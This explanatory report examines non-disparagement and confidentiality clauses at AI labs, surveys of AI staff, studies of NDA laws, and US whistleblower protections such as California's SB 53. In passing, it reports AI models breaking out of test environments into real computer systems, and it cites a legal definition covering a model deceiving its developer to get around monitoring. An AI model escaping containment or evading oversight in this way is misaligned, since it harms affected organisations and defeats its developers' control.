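Liguori was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned in October over the company's military work. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), their departures prompted UK colleagues to look for the same clause in their own contracts, and they found it. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion about what it meant, and some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*.

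People had to check, which suggests that some had forgotten the clause or never noticed it, so it can hardly have discouraged them before then. The publicity may therefore have made some staff more cautious for a time, even as it put pressure on Google. Others clearly did feel constrained. One of the Washington Post's anonymous sources said that the public "deserves to know" about such a consequential technology, and that staff speaking out was often the only way people learned of its harms. Another thought that the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if it was unenforceable.

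In response, a Google executive told UK employees that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. New hires would no longer face restrictions after their employment ended. But Google left existing contracts unchanged, and staff kept pressing for the clause to be removed because the executive's assurance left them unsure what they could safely say.

DeepMind employees therefore have different terms depending on when they joined. A researcher who joins now can criticise Google after leaving without breaking a contract, but one who joined in 2023 has promised never to do so and has only the executive's assurance that Google won't enforce that promise. As reported, neither change lets employees criticise the company publicly while they work there. This matters for safety because current staff know about the models Google is about to release, and former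 staff know mostly about older ones.

Breese describes the executive's statement as a U-turn that Liguori helped to bring about. The timing supports this, since the statement came roughly two weeks after she resigned. According to IBTimes, Google says it does not enforce these restrictions against former employees, which sounds more like its existing practice than a change. None of the reports names a former employee whom Google had pursued under the clause, so both accounts could be accurate. The new contracts are better evidence of a change, since they alter what people sign.

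By December, Google was looking to go further and amend existing contracts retroactively, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Steinhorn credits Liguori's campaign. The change would give longer-serving staff what they asked for, but Google may not follow through. The report also warrants caution because no other outlet has reported the plan, Steinhorn doesn't identify her source, and her newsletter is openly sympathetic to the union drive.

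The union could become another way to change the clause. About 1,200 London employees are due to vote on whether it should negotiate for them. Its organisers mainly want staff to be able to refuse work on certain military projects. DeepMind argues that negotiations can legally cover only matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that argument succeeds, the union may have no right to negotiate over the non-disparagement clause either, although Google could still agree to discuss it.

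By Steinhorn's account, the clause bars employees from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind, which would include a careful objection to a weapons contract. Liguori told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement". She has a point in everyday English, where disparaging someone suggests contempt, but the clause Steinhorn describes would also cover criticism without contempt.

### Meta's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams

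OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said they would not use at least some of these clauses, and there is no public record of any of them taking a former employee to court for criticism. Meta took action in 2025 against a former executive over her memoir. She worked in social media, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI labs, but it shows how a large technology company can use such a clause.

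Facebook dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in 2017, and she signed a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, in which she accused senior executives of sexual harassment and described the company's efforts to win over the Chinese government. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

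Meta took Wynn-Williams to arbitration, where a private arbitrator takes the place of a judge, and argued that she had broken her contract. It did not sue her for defamation, which would have required a court to consider whether her claims were false. The day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed, without ruling on whether what she had written was true. He ordered her to stop promoting the book, to stop making disparaging remarks about the company and, as far as she could, to prevent further publication.

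The order didn't bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, which had never signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. Meta's action probably attracted readers. But the order did restrict Wynn-Williams, who could not give interviews about the book without risking a further breach. She nevertheless testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on emerging technologies, including AI. Meta disputed her testimony.

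In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for every breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that the sum came from the agreement she had signed voluntarily, and that she had not had to pay anything so far. Because the sum applies to each breach, the total has no fixed limit, and an author on a publicity tour could commit several breaches in one interview.

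The case is partly relevant to AI researchers with similar contracts. Meta acted more than seven years after Wynn-Williams left, so a clause with no end date can still be invoked years later. Meta also obtained an order against her within a day of publication, before any full hearing. But she had been a senior executive and had written a book of damaging stories about named people. A company would have much less reason to sue a researcher who posted a critique of a safety report, and suing would draw attention to the critique.

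### How the companies compare

Liguori concluded from her own research that no other leading AI lab had a non-disparagement clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. That may be true of the terms in force today, though OpenAI's old clause also lasted for life and put far more money at risk. Her claim is hard to check because companies rarely publish these contracts. OpenAI's was leaked, Liguori shared her own from DeepMind, and Anthropic described its terms only after an accusation. Reliable evidence is much scarcer for xAI, Microsoft, Meta's AI researchers and the contractors who label training data, and the lack of a scandal at those companies doesn't mean their staff are free to speak.

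| Company | Type of contract | What a refuser or critic stood to lose | Did the clause hide itself? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exit agreement | Vested equity, or access to share sales | Yes, its terms were secret | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024; most former staff released, except those with mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Severance agreements and some non-US employment contracts | Severance pay, for those offered it | Yes, in at least one agreement from 2022 | Removal from standard agreements began in June 2024; signers may say they signed, and Anthropic won't enforce the clause against safety concerns |
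| Google DeepMind | London employment contracts | The job, for a refuser; a possible lawsuit, for a critic | No secrecy term reported | No lifetime ban for new hires; old contracts unchanged, with a promise not to enforce them against leavers and an amendment reportedly under consideration |
| Meta (a social media executive) | Separation agreement from 2017 | $50,000 per breach, for a critic | Not known | Emergency order of March 2025 barred her from promoting her book |

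## How much do these clauses keep from the public?

Nobody can count the statements that people never made, so the evidence on what these contracts keep from the public is indirect. Confidentiality clauses mainly hold back facts, such as a failed test that the company never published. Non-disparagement clauses mainly hold back opinions, such as an expert's view that a published safety plan is weak. Self-concealing clauses can lead the public to mistake silence for approval, which was easy to do with former OpenAI staff while almost nobody outside the company knew what they had signed.

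### Facts that only insiders hold

AI companies publish a lot about safety, including test results for major models, and they sometimes disclose incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Outsiders have much more trouble finding out how a company did its testing, including how long it took, which version of the model it used, which steps it skipped and how many people worked on it.

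Some of this has come out through leaks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, collected 16 cases in which people took concerns to journalists anonymously. The examples in AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* date from March 2025 to February 2026. In one, OpenAI insiders revealed information that readers could not have learned from the published results. They said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions rather than the ones it released. They also recalled that in a previous six-month testing period, some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

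Other cases concerned staffing and internal rules. Elon Musk's xAI had two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist approved a 200-page document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. After the document became public, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the US Senate opened an investigation.

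AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm these accounts, and its collection contains only what leaked. Six of the 16 cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. That could mean those companies behaved worse, or that their staff were more willing to talk to reporters. The cases show what sort of information stays inside the companies by default. A promise not to enforce non-disparagement clauses would have helped these sources very little, because almost everything they revealed was confidential.

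### What restrained Beth Barnes

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, gave the most useful first-hand account in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI labs honestly beyond a few trusted people. She did not list the non-disparagement clause she had signed among the biggest reasons for this.

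She put confidentiality agreements first and the labs' informal power second. A lab can be slightly less keen to collaborate with a critic, or stricter about confidentiality with that person than with others. It can also make life harder for the critic's colleagues, or even fire them, and it can lie to its staff about what the critic did. Her last reason was that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

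Barnes could not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, but she thought signing had probably influenced her because she wanted to be known for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Outside evaluators need a company's cooperation to test its unreleased models, so the people best placed to check a lab's claims also have a strong reason to avoid antagonizing it.

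Her account is limited evidence about other signers. Someone who read the clause more literally than she did would have had more reason to keep quiet. She had also sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, partly to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, while others still had large sums at stake.

Jacob Hilton, who had signed the same kind of agreement, also doubted that OpenAI would have enforced it. He argued that enforcement would have made the company look extremely bad, so the agreement's effect depended mainly on how constrained each signer felt. He admitted that outsiders can't easily judge this. Some signers may have felt quite constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he wrote this, but his view is consistent with Barnes's, and neither was defending the agreements.

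### Former staff who judge their old employer

Some people who left OpenAI went on to evaluate or regulate AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees at the US and UK AI safety institutes, at the US standards agency NIST and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. It could not confirm whether these people had signed non-disparagement agreements. It argued that it is hard to trust someone to evaluate AI companies if they are legally barred from criticising one of them.

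Hilton replied that people in such jobs already have a good reason not to disparage companies, because they need to look impartial. He also noted that several of the jobs required them to give up their equity in AI labs anyway. Another commenter answered that an official who normally avoids strong opinions may sometimes have to voice one, and that a hidden personal incentive to stay quiet would then be serious. Hilton agreed and said his first comment had been too strong.

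The commenters also disagreed about whether signing and then taking such a job was a breach of trust. One side wanted evidence that the agreement had changed what somebody said. The other side asked how anyone could get that evidence, since someone who keeps a promise not to criticise looks the same as someone with no criticisms.

One commenter described what proof might look like. An official in a position of trust would say something bland about OpenAI, and it would later emerge that the official knew of a problem and kept quiet because of the non-disparagement agreement, not ordinary confidentiality. No one in the discussion cited such a case. Piper guessed that OpenAI had already released everyone on the list who had ever signed.

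There is no evidence that the agreements distorted any official's work. But a conflict of interest can be a problem even without such evidence, because it gives people a reason to discount what the official says. Readers who know that an evaluator owns OpenAI equity can take that into account. If the evaluator has also promised, in order to keep the equity, never to criticise OpenAI, and may not disclose the promise, readers will underestimate the conflict. The secrecy clause did the most damage here, because an official who could disclose the promise could at least have stepped aside from decisions about OpenAI.

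### What happened when three states limited NDAs

California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide certain unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) measured how much workers hold back by comparing reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers, before and after the new laws. Its main analysis used about 3.65 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021.

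A simple before-and-after comparison would have misled them, because the states passed other workplace rules at the same time. They therefore compared industries where NDAs were common with industries where they were rarer. A 2017 survey of 33,000 workers put the share covered at 41% in construction and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Rules that affected all industries alike would not widen the gap between them. Some industries might have been changing for unrelated reasons, so the economists also compared each one with the same industry in other states. In simplified form, they estimated:

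*rating = β × (law in force: 0 or 1) × (share of the industry's workers with an NDA) + adjustments for firm, state, industry and month*

If NDAs suppress bad reviews, β should be negative, and the estimate is −0.270. About 60% of workers are covered, so the average effect is −0.270 × 0.6, a fall of about 0.16 stars on a five-star scale, or nearly 5% of the average rating of 3.48. One-star reviews became 16% more common.

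Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) published a later version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The results, which also appear in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), are close to those of the draft:

| Change after the laws | 2022 draft | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average employer rating | down about 5% | down about 6% |
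| Length of the "cons" section | up 8% | up about 8% |
| Length of the "pros" section | no clear change | no change |
| Reviews mentioning harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
| Advice to management | up 3% | up 6% |

In the draft, about 1.9% of reviews mentioned harassment on average, so the 22% rise adds only about four reviews per thousand. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

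Ratings apparently fell because people were reporting more of what already happened, since other research makes it unlikely that workplaces had got worse. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections in states that had limited NDAs.

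The press also learned more. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared companies based in the same three states with companies elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. Coverage of the companies in the three states increased and became more negative, and more articles cited employees as sources. Financial news didn't change, which is consistent with the laws dealing only with misconduct. The study doesn't independently confirm the Glassdoor results, because it relies on the same three laws.

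The effect probably runs in the same direction at AI labs. Glassdoor reviewers were already anonymous and still wrote more freely once the law protected them, so a researcher who signs her essay might gain even more from protection. But the state laws concerned unlawful conduct at work and left trade secrets protected, so the results are weak evidence of whether staff would reveal a model's test results. The economists also grouped confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements together as "broad NDAs", so their figures don't separate the silencing effect of one from that of the other.

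Holstead and colleagues found that the increase in news came only from companies that already received a lot of media attention, as the leading AI labs do. It also came from companies with many employees, where it is harder to work out who talked. A safety team may have only a dozen people who know about a particular test, and weakening their NDAs would not hide which of them spoke to a reporter.

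### What surveys of AI staff have found

There is much less direct evidence from AI staff. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" is a far wider group than the staff of leading labs, so the percentage may not apply to those labs. But confidentiality clauses don't stop colleagues from discussing a safety problem in a meeting, so most of this silence must come from the social pressure that Barnes described.

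In an AIWI survey of people inside the leading labs, most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. A person with that doubt may say nothing even if no contract restricts them. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, as The Information reported.

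A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, could provide more evidence. It is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and includes direct questions about barriers to speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI has promised to report the results, but staff who distrust their employer may be the most likely to take part, and the most cautious may not answer.

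### The departures of 2026

People who left AI labs in 2026 often spoke out. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within days of one another in February. In September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

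Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, act as intended. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In October, David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, published an essay criticising the company's culture and calling for safety measures like those in the nuclear industry (Newsradio 970 KFBX, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*).

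This is little evidence that non-disparagement clauses still keep the main criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic from the public. Both companies had begun dropping the clauses from their standard paperwork two years earlier. But Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely escaped public rebukes from departing researchers before Coxon, and the company had previously used concealed non-disparagement agreements. The lack of rebukes may have been due more to Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously than to the agreements. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because Anthropic has never revealed how many people signed.

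The resignations made public far more opinion than fact. In the passages Nolan quotes, Coxon said he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. Marks pointed to models that had broken into real companies' systems, but AI developers had already announced those incidents. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is closer to inside information, though it is still a general judgement. None of these quotations contains an unpublished test result or describes a skipped safety check.

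Facts of that kind still tend to reach the public through reporters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. That so many were willing to talk suggests that contracts hadn't stopped information from getting out. But readers of such an article cannot question the sources or examine the tests behind their fears.

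Staff at Google DeepMind also spoke out. Sofia Liguori did so despite a clause that forbade it. Alex Turner, a research scientist in California, left over Google's agreement with the Pentagon and then published a long account of his attempts to prevent it. He criticised some of the company's most senior people by name, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism was in its London contracts, so it may not have applied to him.

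Turner still held a good deal back. He quoted nobody's private words without permission and didn't disclose what Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had told him over lunch. He left out most of a staff petition because he had told the signers that it was not public. While campaigning inside the company, he also refused to speak to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change the decision from within and treat the people involved fairly. He admitted that he had left out material that would have supported his argument, and that readers could not check his descriptions. The reasons he gave were his promises and other people's privacy, not his contract, so he would probably have published much the same account without any agreement with Google.

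Current staff also risk dismissal, which resignation letters don't reveal. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three people whom OpenAI had fired said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute. Outsiders will struggle to settle such cases because the evidence may be confidential. Whichever side is right, other employees may become more careful about what they say.

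More than 1,300 employees of leading labs nevertheless signed a letter in July 2026 that called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Signing a letter with that many names is much safer than complaining alone, especially if the letter doesn't accuse the signer's employer of anything.

### Do clauses matter if companies rarely enforce them?

Hilton makes a good point that enforcing these clauses would look terrible, and it fits the fact that none of the main labs is known to have sued a critic. If companies hardly ever use them, perhaps the clauses do little harm.

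Barnes's account is a problem for this argument. She understood from later legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, yet she thought that signing it had still influenced her. A clause can restrain people through conscience or concern for their reputation even when no one threatens to enforce it, and it will then most restrain scrupulous people, whose criticism the public would have most reason to believe.

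Workers outside AI have also silenced themselves before any employer complained. Sockin and colleagues describe Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about racism at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down. She had forgotten signing an NDA as an intern there and feared legal action. Sockin and colleagues also attributed 20–30% of their main effects to news coverage of NDAs, so part of the change came from what workers had heard about these agreements.

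An experiment on noncompete clauses, which limit work for rivals, supports the same conclusion. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers from two finance firms to freelance recruiters, so that some contracts had a noncompete clause and others did not. Removing the clause made workers more mobile. The size of the effect may differ for clauses that restrict criticism, because leaving for a rival is a more practical decision than criticising a former employer. But the experiment isolates the effect of the clause itself, which the studies of state laws cannot do.

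Companies can also enforce secrecy without going to court. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team compared news articles based on leaks with those records to find out which employees had seen the information. An employee who knows about such a tool may decide not to call a reporter even without fearing a lawsuit. Rarely enforced clauses therefore still do harm, but the harm falls unevenly. For current staff, the confidentiality clause is the one with a credible penalty.

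### What secrecy protects

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A thief who learned how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might be able to steal them. A competitor could copy an unpublished training method, which would cost the company its investment and perhaps speed up a race that safety researchers want to slow. Detailed results from testing a model's knowledge of hacking or weapons might include dangerous instructions. Employees who confided in a colleague about harassment or spoke frankly in a meeting also have a claim to privacy.

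These arguments support confidentiality clauses, but not a ban on criticism based on public information, since an essay about a published safety report gives a thief or a competitor nothing new. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* made the same distinction, supporting contracts that stop people from spreading ways to make AI more capable but not those that stop them from criticising AI companies. A self-concealing clause has even less to do with security, because revealing that someone promised not to criticise a company discloses no technical information.

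These reasons don't justify the wording of every confidentiality clause. Suppose a former employee wants to reveal that her company ran only three of five planned safety tests. This would embarrass the company but hardly help an attacker. If she also explained which safeguard had failed and how to get around it, the disclosure could do real damage until the company fixed the safeguard. A clause that covers all non-public information bars both disclosures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own models' break-ins, so they evidently think some accounts of serious failures are safe to publish.

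A secure channel to government could handle some of the difficult cases. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research organisation, recommended a dedicated state hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. Companies could then expect officials to handle sensitive information securely, which would reduce the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors. The public would still depend on those officials to act on the reports or publish what they safely could.

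Barnes wanted labs to protect employees who report safety concerns even when doing so means disclosing confidential information. She also liked an idea she credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given capability level until it had a particular safeguard. Employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display beside the statement. Readers would learn that insiders doubted the promise without learning anything about how the model works. In a small team, though, managers might easily guess who had written the caveat.

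## What does United States law let AI workers say despite a contract?

No US statute gives AI workers a general right to talk about their employer. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so someone who has promised OpenAI not to criticise it normally can't use free speech as a defence for breaking that promise. Several narrower rules override contracts, but most protect a statement only if it concerns a certain subject and goes to a certain recipient. A researcher might safely tell a federal agency about a skipped safety test, yet breach her contract by telling a newspaper the same thing.

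### Telling a federal regulator

The broadest federal rule against silencing clauses comes from securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, adopted Rule 21F-17 under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The official text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The only exception is for certain information connected with a lawyer's representation of a client.

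The rule also applies to private companies and protects people who aren't employees. The law firm Proskauer describes a case in which the SEC sued a sports memorabilia auction platform over agreements with its investors. According to Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?*, the SEC doesn't have to show that a company intended to silence anyone. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing staff report to the agency but made them give up any reward for doing so.

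The rule covers only possible breaches of securities law. An AI company that isn't on the stock market still sells shares to investors, so it could break that law by lying to them about its safety tests. It probably doesn't break that law if it describes a dangerous model honestly. The rule also creates no private right of action, as LexBlog notes, so an employee can't sue under it and has to rely on the SEC to enforce it. BakerHostetler reports that the SEC has imposed multimillion-dollar fines, and that the Justice Department, the tax authority and other federal agencies have similar rules.

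### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on 1 July with a letter to the agency's chair, which became public through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. His firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

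- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements contained securities violations.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

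The last two allegations fit the exit contract that Vox published, but the first two fit it less well because it let signers give information to any state or federal agency. The whistleblowers may have meant other documents, such as the agreements staff signed when they joined. The complaint is confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement and make it tell all past and current staff about their right to report. He told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC would not confirm that a complaint existed, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

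Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Even a few such requests would have shown that staff thought they needed permission. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public.

Kohn considered an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, the safest way to report an AI safety concern, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). That is sensible advice for someone who has seen a company mislead investors, but the two agencies may be able to do little about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

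### Handing over trade secrets

A report about a model may contain trade secrets, such as how the company trained it. Federal law, under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. It protects contractors and consultants as well as employees.

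Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a company policy that does. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee under the federal trade secrets act, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees.

The immunity applies to claims under trade secret law, and the statute does not mention breach of contract. A company could therefore sue over the same disclosure for breaking a contractual promise, and the worker would have to persuade a court that enforcing the promise would be against public policy. She may also have to prove that she qualifies for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. The judge declined to dismiss the case at the outset because nothing yet established what the employee had taken or why.

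### Telling a state attorney general

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, whose general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It lets them report information to any government or law enforcement agency if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models, and doesn't protect reports of a danger that breaks no law.

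SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, gives some protection to workers who report dangers that break no law. Its employee provisions took effect in January 2026 and bind "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, but other companies' newer models have probably passed the threshold since.

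The main protection is for a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, include four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
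- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The term "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights, or it might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. Until one does, an engineer who finds a problem outside her own job can't be sure that the section protects her.

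A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

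This leaves out a lot. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and that a cyberattack doesn't count, however large, if a person directs a model to carry it out. Several smaller accidents might not count either, because the harm must come from one incident. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* shows that a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion, because lost equity value is not property damage under the law.

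Alternatively, and perhaps more usefully, the employee can report that the company has broken SB 53's rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Suppose such a company commits in its framework to five tests before each release but runs only three. Any employee, covered or not, could report that to the attorney general, because section 1102.5 protects reports of any legal violation. If the company had not committed to a particular number, running three tests may be lawful, and she would have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

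California's AI law lets a covered employee report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the public or the press, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting covered employees who "warn the public".

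The full employee section, also on FindLaw, forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents these reports. A company can therefore break the law by including such a clause, even if it never enforces it. A separate subsection bars contracts that prevent disclosures under section 1102.5. SB 53 does not ban non-disparagement clauses, so a company can still forbid a safety researcher to criticise it in public, as long as the contract allows the protected reports. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former staff, so it is unclear how far the section helps someone whose former employer tries to enforce a clause.

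SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, and large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can temporarily halt the retaliation and must consider its chilling effect on other staff. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. The maximum state fine for retaliation, however, is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of the law.

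### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, did not copy SB 53's employee section. Workers there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, which is broader than California's in some ways. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors. They can report an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal and the danger does not threaten 50 people. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

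Illinois has covered similar dangers under its general Whistleblower Act since January 2025, so an employee there does not have to rely on whatever the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, provides. SB 315 and the RAISE Act still help indirectly, because staff can use the general laws to report AI companies that breach the duties these acts impose.

These protections depend on where people work. If a researcher in San Francisco and a colleague in the same job at the company's New York office saw the same lawful but dangerous shortcut, perhaps only the New York colleague would have a clear right to report it.

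### Telling a manager or colleague

SB 53, section 1102.5 and the New York law all protect reports to a superior. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act does too, for staff of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. It covers staff at Google and Meta, but not most staff at privately held labs.

An employee who reports only to the company can still be worse off under securities law. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. Dodd-Frank's rewards can also depend on reporting to the SEC. In a D.C. Circuit case (2026), a worker complained inside her company, which passed the allegations to the government. The SEC investigated and collected a penalty, and she then applied for a share. She received nothing because she hadn't given the SEC her information before it finished,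 let alone within the 120 days it allows after an internal complaint.

The National Labor Relations Act also lets most private-sector workers discuss their pay and conditions and act together to improve them. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, applied it to a severance agreement from McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital. Colvin (2023), in *Severance agreements just became more favorable to workers*, explains that the board considered the agreement's secrecy and non-disparagement clauses so broad that anyone who signed would give up rights under the act. For example, the secrecy clause stopped workers from discussing the agreement with their union. The board held that merely offering such terms was unlawful.

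The decision still stood in 2026, when Venable discussed whether the board would revisit it, but it has weakened. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance telling its staff to apply the decision broadly. Companies that use such clauses now have less reason to expect a challenge.

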